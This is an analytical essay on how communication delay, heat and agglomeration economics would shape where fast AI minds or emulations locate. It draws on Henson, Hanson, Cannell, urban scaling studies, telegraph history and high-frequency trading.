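Henson's calculation starts with a sphere 300 metres in diameter, so that no two minds are more than 300 metres apart. The sphere's surface is about 283,000 square metres. Eric Drexler, who popularized nanotechnology, had estimated that one mind's computer would be roughly the volume of a coffee cup, which Henson rounded to a cube 10 centimetres on a side. One layer of these cubes over the surface holds about 28 million minds. Each draws 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the power a human brain uses, and Henson assumed that more efficient hardware would supply the remaining factor of a thousand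 in speed.

Henson gives the total power as 540 gigawatts, but his own inputs come to about 560, or roughly a sixth of the electricity the world now generates. A litre of seawater per second would cool each mind, and the water would warm by about 5 °C. Cooling the whole sphere would take about one and a half times the flow of the Mississippi. He would also leave perhaps a tenth of the computers empty, so that two minds who wanted to talk with less delay could move into neighbouring ones.

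Running ten times faster shrinks the sphere's diameter to a tenth and its surface to a hundredth. Henson called the resulting limit on community size a "physics-enforced oligarchy". By his figures, a community could have 2.8 billion members at 100,000 times human speed, 280,000 at ten million times, and only 2,800 at a hundred million times.

The factor of 100 comes from arranging the cubes in a single layer. If they filled the whole sphere, it would hold about 14 billion minds, and each tenfold speed-up would shrink the community by a factor of 1,000. But those minds would draw about 280 terawatts, roughly 14 times the power humanity now uses in all forms. Heat, more than delay, limits Henson's population to 28 million. Henson also assumes that the same small cube is enough at every speed. If a mind's hardware grows in proportion to its speed, as Hanson expects, then even the single layer's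 population falls by a factor of 1,000 with each tenfold speed-up.

Several of Henson's delays are too long. At a speed-up of a million, he puts the round trip to the other side of the Earth at three subjective days and the round trip to the Moon at two months. The correct figures are about a day and a half if the light follows the Earth's surface, and about a month for the Moon. He seems to have doubled times that already included the return. For a computer on the far side of Earth's orbit, 299 million kilometres away, he gives 2,169 years. Light makes that round trip in 33 minutes, or 63 subjective years.

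That last error affects his argument, because he doubted that a single political community could survive with two thousand years between question and answer. A sixty-three-year delay is too long for conversation, but many universities, churches and states have lasted far longer. His figure of 20 million years for a spacecraft ten light-years away is correct, and his doubt is well founded in that case.

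### Hanson's reply and what it concedes

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Henson On Ems*. He found most of the engineering reasonable, apart from the 10-centimetre cube, which he thought could be far off. But he rejected the two assumptions that determine the result.

One objection is that ems would run as fast as they can to seem attractive. Hanson replied that ems do not reproduce through sex, and that competition would favour those who spent little on it. Some sexual motive would survive because it is deep in human nature, but it would not set the speed of the whole economy. Speed is also expensive. A million-fold speed-up should cost about a million times as much, and most people today do not spend like billionaires to seem attractive because they can't afford to.

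Hanson also objected to the idea that talking distance sets the size of cities and cultures. People maintained integrated cultures when messages took weeks to arrive. Today nearly everyone can talk to everyone else without much delay, yet there are still many cultures. The size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour than on how far they can talk. He concluded that ems might well have some unit of organization that matches the distance of easy conversation, but that important interactions would also happen at larger scales.

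Hanson's historical points are good, but they count against part of his own case. If cultures held together despite delays of weeks, the 15 kilometres within which kilo-ems can meet is not a natural boundary for their society. Three subjective weeks for a kilo-em is half an hour of clock time, long enough for light to travel 270 million kilometres and back. The Moon is well within that distance, and Mars is within it much of the time. By the standard Hanson used against Henson, kilo-ems could share one culture across much of the inner solar system.

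The point about commuting further weakens his case. If commuting set the size of human cities, and most ems don't commute, then ems lack the main force that shaped those cities. Communication delay can replace that force only where work depends on constant conversation. Any other pressure to cluster has to come from shared facilities and the slow movement of goods.

However, a shared culture can tolerate longer delays than a shared production line. Merchants could trade with partners months away, but nobody ran a workshop across such distances. Hanson's reply is compatible with ems working closely together in dense clusters, with looser ties among the clusters. But it implies that delay alone is no reason for those clusters to all be in one city or on one planet.

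### Cannell's argument that fast civilizations turn inward

In a 2011 LessWrong post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, Jacob Cannell used the same arithmetic to argue for a broader conclusion, that fast minds would lose interest in space because the speed of light favours growth inward, toward smaller and denser machines.

Cannell compares communication delay with the time a brain needs for its smallest step, about a millisecond. When messengers took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion times as long as that step. New ideas arose in each place faster than they could travel, so languages and cultures drifted apart. A worldwide connection now takes 200 to 300 milliseconds, short enough for conversation, and Cannell thinks cultures have begun to converge. If minds ran a million times faster, the delay would again be hundreds of millions of times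 as long as their smallest step. He likens that to the Roman Empire, or to the United States before the telegraph and the Civil War. If minds ran a billion times faster, the delay relative to thinking speed would be worse than in prehistory, and he doubts that world governments or modern markets could survive it.

The comparison with Rome is too pessimistic. By Cannell's figures, a worldwide round trip at a speed-up of a million would take between two and three and a half subjective days. A letter took weeks to cross the Roman Empire, and the Pony Express took about ten days to carry mail from Missouri to California. Minds at that speed, spread over the whole Earth, would be in closer touch than people in the Roman Empire or in the United States of the Pony Express era. Cannell's conclusion is much more plausible at a speed-up of a billion, where a worldwide round trip takes six to ten subjective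 years.

His calculations for the billion-fold case contain some slips. Light would travel 30 centimetres in a subjective second, not the 300 he gives. At 100 billion clock cycles per second, it would travel 3 millimetres per cycle, not 3 centimetres. He concludes that a mind at this speed would have to fit into a desktop computer, but the corrected figures set a tighter limit. Signals in a human brain take up to about a tenth of a second. To match that delay, a billion-fold mind would have to fit within 3 centimetres, about the size of a walnut.

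Cannell also estimates how long such a mind would take to cross the Atlantic as data, using all the cables of the time. For a mind of 100 trillion bytes, he gives about ten seconds of clock time and hundreds of thousands of subjective years, but ten seconds would be only 317 subjective years. At the cable capacity he quotes, 8 trillion bits per second, the transfer would take 100 seconds, or about 3,200 subjective years. For a kilo-em, 100 seconds would feel like a little over a day. An em could pause while its data travelled, which would make the move much easier than these times suggest, so ems could still commute in a sense.

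### Whether delay would stop fast minds from spreading

Cannell predicts that fast societies would break up into small groups that rarely hear from one another, and that they would stay where they are. The second prediction does not follow from the first, because delay limits the size of each community but not the number of communities. Tim Freeman, a reader commenting on Henson's article, pointed out that even a tiny community can send out others like itself. If each of those does the same, the universe still fills up with computers, run by what he called "squabbling fiefdoms".

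A reader of Cannell's post objected that he had not properly separated delay from *bandwidth*, the amount of data a link carries per second. Cannell replied that he had discussed both, and that both make cultures diverge. He had calculated that a link carrying a billion bytes per second would deliver only about a thousand bytes per subjective second to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. Spending more on cables can increase bandwidth, but it can't make light travel faster. A distant group with ample bandwidth can therefore receive a whole library at once, but a few subjective days or years late. Another reader suggested that distant minds would write longer messages, as people did when letters were slow. They could also keep local copies of anything they often need, which Cannell proposed for the contents of the internet.

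Long messages do not help with every task. Two designers who keep changing their plans in response to each other gain little from receiving a whole library a month later. One of Cannell's readers similarly argued that if consciousness depends on many steps in strict order, a single mind could not usefully be divided between Earth and Jupiter's moons, although a group of separate minds could be.

A fast mind can also avoid the wait by pausing or running slowly, as an em could on a long voyage. Pausing need not waste hardware, since another mind can rent it. The fast mind can instead do other work while it waits. A reader of Henson's article noted that Ferdinand Magellan's backers did not sit idle during the three years his expedition took to sail around the world. A mind a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects in the meantime.

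In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Anders Sandberg extends this from single minds to whole societies. He describes systems built in layers, in which small units work fast internally and exchange results more slowly, and larger groups of units exchange results more slowly still. A civilization organized this way could act on a timescale that suits the outside universe, even if its members think so fast that the outside universe seems frozen to them. Human institutions already work like this to some extent. A space agency can run a mission for 30 years even though nobody on its staff can concentrate for more than a few hours.

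Cannell dropped the argument from patience after readers challenged it. One wrote that a mind's concern for the future probably depends more on how long it expects to live and how far ahead it can plan than on how fast it thinks. Cannell agreed, and added that a high speed-up makes every investment seem slower, including investment in better computers, so it gives no special reason to avoid space. He suggested deleting his sentence about how long interstellar travel would feel.

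The remaining argument is economic and has little to do with delay. Starships are enormously expensive, and colonists might need a century or more to double their population, while a society of AIs that stayed home could double in a few years by making computers smaller and more efficient. Cannell points to Antarctica, which people have left nearly empty although it is far easier to reach than Mars. He thinks expanding into space would make sense only once computing had completely stopped improving. The strength of this argument depends on how fast the economy grows and how much a distant project returns, which can't be determined from light-travel times.

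### One group that leaves

Several of Cannell's readers thought his case would fail even if he were right about most minds, because a single group with other aims could spread through space on its own. An AI built to maximize some physical product, for example, would accept any wait that raised the final total. The more independent groups there are, the less likely it is that all of them stay. If each of 1,000 groups had a 99% chance of staying and decided independently, the chance that every one stayed would be about 1 in 23,000. Cannell also predicts that delay splits societies apart, which would increase the number of groups.

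The groups might not decide independently, though. Cannell replied that even minds determined to copy themselves would choose the fastest way to multiply, which for all of them would be to stay home as long as computers kept improving. If expansion loses money for everyone, adding more groups changes little. His critics answered that physics probably limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, and that fast minds would reach the limit quickly. A group that had already left would then own the resources it had reached first, which gives groups a reason to leave before growth at home ends.

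Cannell doubted that there is any such limit. Reversible computing has no known minimum energy per step, and he thought future physics might allow further gains. One reader replied that incoming data fills a reversible machine's memory, which the machine must then expand or erase, and that this takes energy. Cannell may be right that the limit is far off, but his argument works only if it is never reached, and nothing in known physics supports that.

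He also cited *Fermi's paradox*, the puzzle that people see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy old enough to have produced many. Cannell distinguished four possibilities, based on whether other civilizations exist and whether civilizations expand. He argued that observation rules out the possibility that others exist and civilizations expand, which makes turning inward more likely. That is correct, but how much more likely depends on how common civilizations are. If all four possibilities start out equally likely, the chance that civilizations expand falls from a half to a third. If there is only a 1% chance that any others exist, it falls from 50% to 49.7%.

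A single group leaving Earth would matter much more for the distant future of the galaxy than for the first decades of an AI economy. A small expedition can break Cannell's pattern while nearly all computers, factories and minds remain on Earth. His critics are more convincing than he is on whether anyone would ever leave, but they barely address where most of the economy would be in the meantime.

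AIs that stayed near home would not necessarily leave resources elsewhere to humans. A reader asked whether superfast AIs might leave most of the world to slow humans, since they could make so little use of distant places. Cannell answered that most of these AIs would probably spend their time in simulated worlds but would still want energy and matter to run those worlds.

### Other proposals for compact civilizations

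Sandberg considers how large a single computer can usefully be. If a signal has to cross a sphere of radius R within one processing step of length t, R can be at most ct/2. A computer the size of the Earth could therefore complete about 25 such steps a second, while one with steps of a billionth of a second could be at most 30 centimetres across. If an answer has to come back within the same step, the limit on R falls to ct/4, which is the distance rule again, with the sphere's diameter as d and τ/s as t.

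Heat also limits how large a fast computer can be. Sandberg calculates that a sphere of very dense hardware that sheds heat only by radiating it from its surface could have a radius of about 470 metres. If the hardware ran at 3% of full speed, it could give off a thousandth of the heat, and the radius could grow to 470 kilometres. The slower sphere would do more computing in total, but its parts would be less closely connected. Giant computers are therefore possible despite delay, but their owners would have to choose between one fast, unified system and a much larger, looser one.

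The futurist John Smart goes furthest in the other direction. According to his *transcension hypothesis*, advanced intelligence everywhere may be bound to move into "inner space". Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, says he first presented the idea to an academic audience at a Royal Society conference in 2010. In the summary by Messerly (2016), *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"*, civilizations keep making their technology denser, smaller and more efficient until they end up in something like a black hole. The hypothesis rests on a supposed law of development for all civilizations, but people have observed only one, at an early stage. It gives no distance or date that would help locate an AI economy in its first years.

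Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, makes a more modest case in *Against the Empire* (2008). He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading to gain resources, with a "city-state", which focuses on using what it has more efficiently. He argues that delay, limited bandwidth and noise make a civilization less efficient beyond some size. He also thinks the urge to spread comes from biological evolution and would fade in minds that no longer reproduce biologically. The death of a star need not force such a civilization to leave, because fusion turns less than 1% of the star's mass into energy, and the gravity of the remnant holds at least ten times as much energy.

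That expectation about motives is the weak part, because competition can favour groups that spread even if nobody in them has an inherited urge to do so. In Hanson's scenario, for example, firms copy ems whenever another worker would be profitable. Ćirković also expects his city-states to watch the rest of the galaxy closely with telescopes and probes, and perhaps to bring materials home from nearby planetary systems.

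Not every proposal of this kind depends on delay. A later review, Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), includes a suggestion by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum that civilizations stay compact or spread very slowly because rapid expansion between the stars takes too many resources to sustain. This limit would apply however fast or slowly their members think.

### Why delay does not favour Earth

A civilization can stay compact and still move far from where it began. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, describe small, efficient civilizations that migrate toward the cold outer parts of the galaxy to compute with less energy. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a joule can erase about 100 times as many bits at 3 degrees above absolute zero as at room temperature. Dust and starlight keep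 real computers from getting that cold, but temperatures fall with distance from the galactic centre. The minds would stay close to one another while the whole group moved thousands of light-years.

Henson's spheres are compact too, and he puts them on Earth because its oceans supply the cold water they need. Without that need, the same 300-metre sphere would have the same internal delays on the Moon or near another star, because the distance rule depends only on the speed of light, the speed-up and the tolerance for waiting.

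Delay does favour Earth when the people or machines a mind works with are there. For a person, with s = 1 and a tolerance of two seconds, the rule gives a maximum distance of 300,000 kilometres. An AI in geostationary orbit could hold a telephone-like conversation with someone on the ground, but the Moon, with a round trip of 2.6 seconds, is slightly too far. Delay therefore gives AIs that talk with people all day or control machines in factories on Earth a reason to stay nearby, but not AIs that deal mainly with one another.

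At the start of an AI economy, nearly all the minds, customers and machines a newcomer might want to reach would be on Earth. A kilo-em that moved to the Moon alone would wait 43 subjective minutes for a reply from anyone it had left behind, which is a strong deterrent if its work depends on conversation. If its whole team moved together, the members could communicate with one another as quickly as before.

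## Studies of people: what nearness is worth when messages are cheap

Whether a group of fast minds would move away from its neighbours depends on how much it gains from being near them. So far, we have measurements of that gain only for people. People can call or message one another for almost nothing, yet firms still pay high rents to be close together. Redding (2023) reports in *The Economics of Cities* that in 2010, the tenth of New York City's census tracts with the most valuable land held 64% of the city's jobs on 7% of its land.

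Redding separates natural advantages, such as a deep harbour, from the advantage of being near other people and firms. Earth offers an AI economy both kinds, the first through its air and water and the second through its factories and customers. Research on cities mostly tries to measure the value of being near others.

### How much density raises productivity

Duranton and Puga put the elasticity of productivity with respect to density at about 0.04, meaning that productivity rises by about 0.04% when density rises by 1%. Doubling a city's density therefore raises output per worker by 2.8% (2^0.04 ≈ 1.028), and a tenfold increase in density raises it by just under 10%. Patenting rises faster, with an elasticity of about 0.20, though part of that reflects the number of research laboratories in dense places.

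Dense places might be productive for reasons other than density. A good site, for example, could attract people and also make them more productive. To rule this out, some researchers use only the part of present density predicted by how dense a place was long ago, when its advantages were different. Others compare counties that won a large new factory with the runners-up. Duranton and Puga conclude from such studies that density itself affects productivity.

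Able people may also prefer big cities, so researchers usually follow the same workers as they move. Natural talent moves with the workers, so the change in their pay reflects the place. Jorge De la Roca and Puga used this method and found that workers in dense and less dense cities start out much alike. About half of the pay gain comes from working in a denser city now. The other half builds up over time, as people in denser cities gain more valuable experience, which they keep when they leave.

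### How quickly the gain fades with distance

The division of Berlin let economists measure how near a neighbour has to be to matter. West Berlin lost access for decades to the city's main pre-war business district, which ended up in East Berlin. In *The Economics of Density* (2015), Ahlfeldt, Redding and colleagues compared land prices, jobs and residents on thousands of city blocks in 1936, 1986 and 2006. During the division, land prices and jobs in West Berlin were no longer higher closer to the old centre. After reunification, the old pattern re-emerged. Little changed along stretches of the Wall far from the old centre, which suggests that prices moved because of the loss of neighbours rather than the Wall itself.

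They then fitted a model in which the productivity of a block depends on the number of jobs around it, with distant jobs counting for less. The estimated elasticity was 0.07, and a job t minutes away counted for e^(−0.36t) as much as one next door. The benefit therefore falls to 70% after one minute of travel, 16% after five and less than 3% after ten. Ten minutes is about 830 metres on foot or four kilometres by train. The data from reunification alone gave a smaller elasticity, 0.05, and a faster decline with distance, so the exact rates are uncertain.

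The 0.07 estimate is higher than most partly because it holds travel times fixed. Real cities usually spread outward as they grow, which puts more of the new neighbours out of reach. An em city that spread outward would lose some of its gains in the same way.

Advertising agencies in Manhattan show a similar pattern within one trade. Arzaghi and Henderson (2006), in *Networking Off Madison Avenue*, counted more than 1,000 agencies in the southern half of the island, and Manhattan as a whole took in 24% of the industry's US receipts. In interviews, agencies said that informally exchanging ideas with close neighbours was critical to their success. Using census data with very detailed locations, the published version of *Networking off Madison Avenue* found that nearby agencies strongly affected productivity, and that this effect declined extremely rapidly with distance. Ahlfeldt and colleagues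 put the limit of the effect at about 500 metres.

These distances reflect how long people take to walk or ride to a meeting, so they do not carry over directly to minds that can travel as data. A kilo-em could reach the far side of the Earth by fibre in a tenth of a second, or 100 subjective seconds. If the Berlin formula applied to subjective travel time, a neighbour there would keep about 55% of its value. A neighbour on the Moon, more than 21 subjective minutes away, would keep less than a thousandth.

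This is only an illustration. It assumes that the link can send a mind without adding to the delay, or that a stored copy at the other end needs only an update, and that distant neighbours are less useful to people because of travel time rather than fares or effort. If these assumptions are roughly right, a kilo-em's neighbourhood would be about the size of a planet, and the rapid decline in neighbours' usefulness with distance within human cities would be poor evidence for packing kilo-ems into a single city.

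### Whether output outruns population

Hanson's model uses a much larger gain, 10% for each doubling of a city's population. His figures match those of Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, whose co-authors include Geoffrey West. They compared cities within the United States, China and Europe and fitted the total of some quantity, Y, to the population, N, with the formula

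Y = Y₀ × N^β

where Y₀ is a constant. If β is above 1, the total rises faster than population. They found exponents of 1.12 for American wages, between 1.13 and 1.26 for economic output, and 1.27 for American patents. Road surface in Germany had an exponent of 0.83, so larger cities needed less road per person. The exponents for serious crime and new AIDS cases, 1.16 and 1.23, give exactly the 12% and 17% per doubling that Hanson uses.

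An exponent is easy to misread as a percentage. *Urban Scaling and Effects of Municipal Boundaries* (2022) gives the correct calculation for the Netherlands, where the exponent β is about 1.15. A city with twice the population has 2^1.15, or 2.22, times the output, which is 11% more per person, not 15%. In a 2026 episode of the podcast Mindscape, Bettencourt said the gain was 16% per doubling, but the exponent his theory predicts, one and one-sixth, gives only 12%.

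The theory treats a city's output as the product of meetings between people. The extra exponent is H/[D(D + H)], where D is the number of dimensions the city fills and H is the dimension of the paths people take through it. Streets spread over a surface, so D is 2, and a person's daily path is roughly a line, so H is 1. The extra exponent is then one-sixth. Bettencourt said on the podcast that a city in three dimensions would have a different exponent. With D = 3 the formula gives one-twelfth, or about 6% per doubling. Hanson's em city is three-dimensional, so on this theory its gain would be well below his 10%. It also isn't clear that the theory applies to ems, since they don't need to move to meet.

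Critics dispute whether the pattern exists outside a few definitions of a city. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, built more than 20,000 alternative maps of the cities of England and Wales by varying the population density and share of commuters required for an area to count as part of a city. Total income rose in proportion to population on every map. Patents rose faster than population when the analysis included all towns of over 10,000 people, but not clearly so when the minimum was 50,000. Places like Cambridge, rather than the largest cities, were the most inventive for their size.

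The income exponent depends on how city boundaries are drawn in the United States too. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) found an exponent of 1.08 for US cities under one official definition of a city and 1.04 when cities were defined by density.

Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) replied in *The hypothesis of urban scaling* that a bad map hides the effect. Merging two separate cities assumes contacts that their residents do not have, which moves the estimated exponent toward 1. Splitting a city into pieces can also hide the gain. This is a good objection to any single map, but it is harder to believe that all 20,000 were bad in the same way. Arcaute and colleagues suggest a more likely explanation, which is that London dominates the economy of a small country and its influence may reach too far for any map to divide the country neatly into cities.

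Large cities may also have higher wages because of who lives in them. *Urban scaling and the regional divide* (Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström, 2019) uses records on 1.29 million employed Swedish men, including cognitive test scores. Total wages scaled with city population with an exponent of 1.082. Of the excess above 1, 0.035 came from higher employment in large cities and 0.047 from higher pay. Controlling for education, experience, ability and creative occupations reduced the pay component to 0.028, while following men who moved to larger cities gave 0.050. Keuschnigg and colleagues conclude that contact among people explains between 34% and 61% of the pattern, and that the rest comes from productive people moving to big cities.

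Even a correct comparison of cities may not show what happens when one city grows. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) reports that the built area of individual cities grows roughly in proportion to their populations, but comparing cities at a single date gives an exponent of only 0.5 to 0.7. For wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015, the exponent across cities stayed close to 1.13, while the average exponent over time within a city was between 4 and 5. Wages rose over those decades for many reasons besides population, so the higher exponent does not show that growth itself made cities that much more productive. But because the two kinds of exponent can differ this much, Hanson needs a separate argument to go from comparing cities to growing one through ten or twenty doublings.

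The size of the gain determines how large an em city can usefully become. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, cooling pipes fill 20% of a small city and two more percentage points each time its volume doubles. For this example, the table gives the number of doublings after which output per cubic metre stops rising.

| Source of the estimate | Exponent for output per person | Gain per doubling | Doublings until the peak |
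|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's figure | 0.14 | 10% | 30 |
| Theory of meetings, three dimensions | 0.083 | 5.9% | 23 |
| Swedish wages, higher estimate | 0.050 | 3.5% | 11 |
| Usual estimate for density | 0.04 | 2.8% | 4 |
| Swedish wages, lower estimate | 0.028 | 2.0% | 0 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the usual estimate is for density and the others are for population. Cheaper piping would also move every peak outward. Even so, the case for one enormous city looks much weaker with estimates that account for who lives in cities than with Hanson's figure.

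The drawbacks of crowding are no easier to measure. *Superlinear cities, finite limits* (2026), a study of Australian urban areas, found that the exponent for rent exceeded the one for income by 0.046 where the income data were complete. The difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Counting only trips under 50 kilometres gave an exponent of 1.15 for total commuting distance, while including trips of up to 250 kilometres gave 1.06.

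Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026) studied city growth using satellite images from 1975 to 2025 and American census records back to 1850. In *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, they found that large cities grow faster than smaller ones early in a country's urbanization, but that cities of all sizes later grow at similar rates. Hanson's scenario of a handful of giant cities requires large cities to keep growing faster.

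### The telegraph and the price of cotton

Studies of cities mix the effects of message delay with those of the time and trouble of travel. The first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable separated the two, because it sped up news but not ships. Until the cable was fully working on 28 July 1866, steamships took ten days on average to carry news across the ocean, the economist Claudia Steinwender explained in a blog post for the LSE. An American exporter had to decide how much cotton to ship to Britain based on prices more than a week old.

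In *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, Steinwender (2018) collected prices, shipments and news reports from the newspapers of the time. After the cable opened, the gap between American and British cotton prices became smaller and steadier. Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein (2021) report that the average gap fell by 35%. Exports grew and varied more, which makes sense if merchants were responding to news that had previously reached them too late. Steinwender estimated that the faster news was worth 8% of the value of the exports.

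For a kilo-em, ten subjective days are a little over 14 minutes of clock time, in which light travels 260 million kilometres. Mars is often nearer than that, so a kilo-em on Earth would hear from Mars about as promptly as a cotton merchant heard from across the Atlantic before the telegraph cable. Cotton was the most important good in Atlantic trade even then, so a delay of this length hinders trade but does not stop it. The comparison applies only to news, because the merchant's cotton arrived in weeks, while goods from Mars would take subjective centuries.

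Investment may be more sensitive to delay than trade. Wache (2023) found that the spread of telegraph cables in the 19th century more than doubled the flow of capital from the United Kingdom to the places they reached. Countries with a cable might have attracted investors anyway, so Wache estimated the cables' effect using the ruggedness of the seabed, which affected where companies could lay cables but had little to do with a country's prospects. The effect was stronger for businesses than for governments. If fast minds reacted to late news as these investors did, distant projects would have trouble raising money even if they could find customers.

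### What people lose by working apart

Remote work shows what people gain from sharing a room when messages arrive almost instantly. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav (2022), in *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, put 602 people into pairs and gave each pair five minutes to think of creative uses for a product. Pairs in the same room came up with about 17 ideas on average, compared with about 15 for pairs on video. The video pairs were no worse at choosing their best idea. In an experiment with 1,490 engineers in five countries at a telecommunications company, those on video also came up with fewer ideas.

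Eye tracking showed that people on video looked more at their partner and less at the room. Brucks and Levav argue that this narrow focus also narrows the search for ideas. If they are right, the loss comes from the screen, not the distance. Ems in a shared virtual room would have as much to look at as people in a real one.

Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company with two office buildings several blocks apart in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023). Engineers in the same building as their whole team received 22% more online comments on their code than those with a teammate in the other building. Most of that difference disappeared when the pandemic sent everyone home, which is good evidence that nearness had caused it. Sitting together made engineers better trained in the long run, but it reduced the amount of code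 they wrote in the short run, especially for the senior engineers who gave the advice.

Working apart for part of the week did no measurable harm in a trial described in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang, 2024). The Chinese travel company Trip.com divided 1,612 employees into two groups by birthday and let one group work from home two days a week. Resignations in that group fell by a third. Over the next two years, the two groups had similar performance reviews and promotion rates. The employees who worked from home still met three days a week, so the trial does not show that they could have worked as well without meeting.

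Distance may hurt teams more on the hardest problems. Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023), in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, examined 20 million research articles and 4 million patents and found that remote teams were less likely than local ones to make breakthroughs. The study was observational, and researchers may choose distant partners for different kinds of work.

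All this research compares being in the same room with communicating by screen, and in most of it a reply takes a fraction of a second either way. Fast minds can make a virtual room as good as a real one, but they cannot make a distant reply arrive sooner. The telegraph is therefore a better guide to their situation than the video call.

### Which gains an AI economy would keep

Learning looks like the easiest of the human gains from clustering to replace. An engineer who sits near experienced colleagues improves over several years, and nobody can copy that skill into another engineer, but a developer can copy a trained model. If the model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, a link that carries 100 billion bits per second can transmit it in 160 seconds. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as about two days, far less than an apprenticeship. The half of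 the density gain that De la Roca and Puga trace to accumulated experience would then be available wherever the model can be sent.

New ideas are different, because nobody can copy a discovery before someone makes it. Duranton and Puga describe a study that used smartphone locations to identify chance meetings between employees of technology firms in Silicon Valley. The more often two firms' employees met by chance, the more the firms later cited each other's patents. AIs could look for such connections deliberately, by reading everything that other AIs publish. The main obstacle would be secrecy, and a company that won't share its model's weights with a rival won't do so just because the rival is nearby. Human employees let ideas slip in conversation, but it is unclear whether AIs would, or whether their owners would allow it.

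The benefits of matching also look weaker. In dense German cities, better workers are more likely to end up at better firms, but copying workers would remove most of that advantage. Swiss telephone records, which Duranton and Puga also discuss, suggest that people in dense areas find partners who suit them better, though they do not talk to more people than others do. With a good search engine, AIs might find suitable partners anywhere on Earth. Matching would still need nearness when the partners are physical, such as a damaged machine and the one workshop equipped to repair it.

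Sharing equipment and supplies is the benefit of nearness that survives best, because it never depended on conversation. For example, suppose 100 separate sites each expect one random failure of a certain part before the next delivery. Each site needs three spares to be about 98% sure of not running out, so together they hold 300. If all the machines were at one site, 120 spares would give the same assurance, because more failures than expected in some machines would largely be offset by fewer in others. Sharing backup power, cooling equipment and repair crews helps for the same reason.

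Chip supply is a weak reason for AIs to crowd into one city, but a better reason to stay on a planet where a replacement chip arrives in a day or two. Duranton and Puga note that the pull of suppliers on an industry depends on its need for crucial inputs that come from only a few places, not on the total amount it buys. Advanced chips are such an input, since most of them come from Taiwan. But most of the data centres that use them are elsewhere, because chips are light, valuable and easy to fly, while electricity and cooling water are much harder to move.

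These shared facilities would attract slow AIs as well as fast ones, because an idle computer costs its owner the same whether it had been running fast minds or slow ones. An AI economy might therefore form dense clusters even if Hanson is wrong about typical speeds, and those clusters would be located near power and machinery rather than around the fastest minds.

### Beyond the range of human cities

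Bettencourt and his co-authors note that data rarely exist for places with fewer than a few thousand people and that the largest cities have tens of millions, so the sizes we can study span a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Hanson's city of a trillion would be 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the largest of these. We can't tell from existing cities whether a gain of a few per cent per doubling would continue up to that size, stop or reverse.

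Studies of people also come from a world where conversation and physical work happen at compatible speeds. An engineer can walk over to a colleague, ask a question and return before the program has finished running. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a nearby colleague still answers quickly, but even a short repair takes weeks of subjective time. People have never had to organize offices around such a difference, so their habits are weak evidence of whether fast minds would place more value on being near one another or near the machines.

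## Observed machine industries: trading firms and AI data centers

Two industries already depend on machines that react faster than people can, and the machines' owners can choose sites without considering workers' commutes. High-frequency trading firms put their servers as close to an exchange as they can. AI companies pack chips tightly inside each building but have begun to put the buildings hundreds of kilometres apart.

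### What trading firms pay for microseconds

High-frequency trading firms use software to buy and sell within fractions of a second. Part of their profit comes from *latency arbitrage*, which means acting on public news before others have adjusted their prices. For example, when a contract on the S&P 500 share index rises in Chicago, offers to sell related shares in New York briefly remain at the old price. The fastest firm buys at that price, while the firm that made the offer tries to cancel it.

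Trading firms therefore rent space for their servers inside the exchange's own data centre, which is called *co-location*. *Liquid Speed* (2019) cites an average delay between exchange and trader of as little as 31 microseconds for heavily traded instruments on the New York Stock Exchange. A signal travels about six kilometres through fibre in that time, so signals from a server in the next city would arrive far too late.

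Some trading firms race to send signals between cities. Light would take 5.8 milliseconds to travel the roughly 1,150 kilometres from Chicago to New York through a perfectly straight fibre. Microwaves travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum and need only 3.8 milliseconds, so firms relay signals along chains of radio towers. Microwave links carry less data than fibre and can fail in bad weather, but according to *Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015), traders would much rather have a link that is faster than everyone else's, even if it sometimes drops out.

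Researchers had trouble measuring these races because ordinary market data omit the losers' failed orders. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to buy or cancel. The records cover every share in the FTSE 350, an index of large British companies, for nine weeks in late 2015. The sample contains 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days, according to the NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

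The average share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometres. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. An average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year in total. They calculated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%.

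Those records are 11 years old, but the pattern probably persists. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found orders reaching the Chicago Mercantile Exchange within microseconds of one another, and it treats races as the leading explanation. The exchange's public data cannot confirm this because they omit failed orders.

Trading clearly shows that machines can gain from being close together, but a trading firm gains only by being faster than its rivals. It would gain nothing if everyone's signals arrived twice as fast. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm has to pay for speed because the others do, and investors bear the cost. Placing trading servers close together therefore mostly changes which firm profits, whereas engineers in a city become more productive when they exchange ideas sooner.

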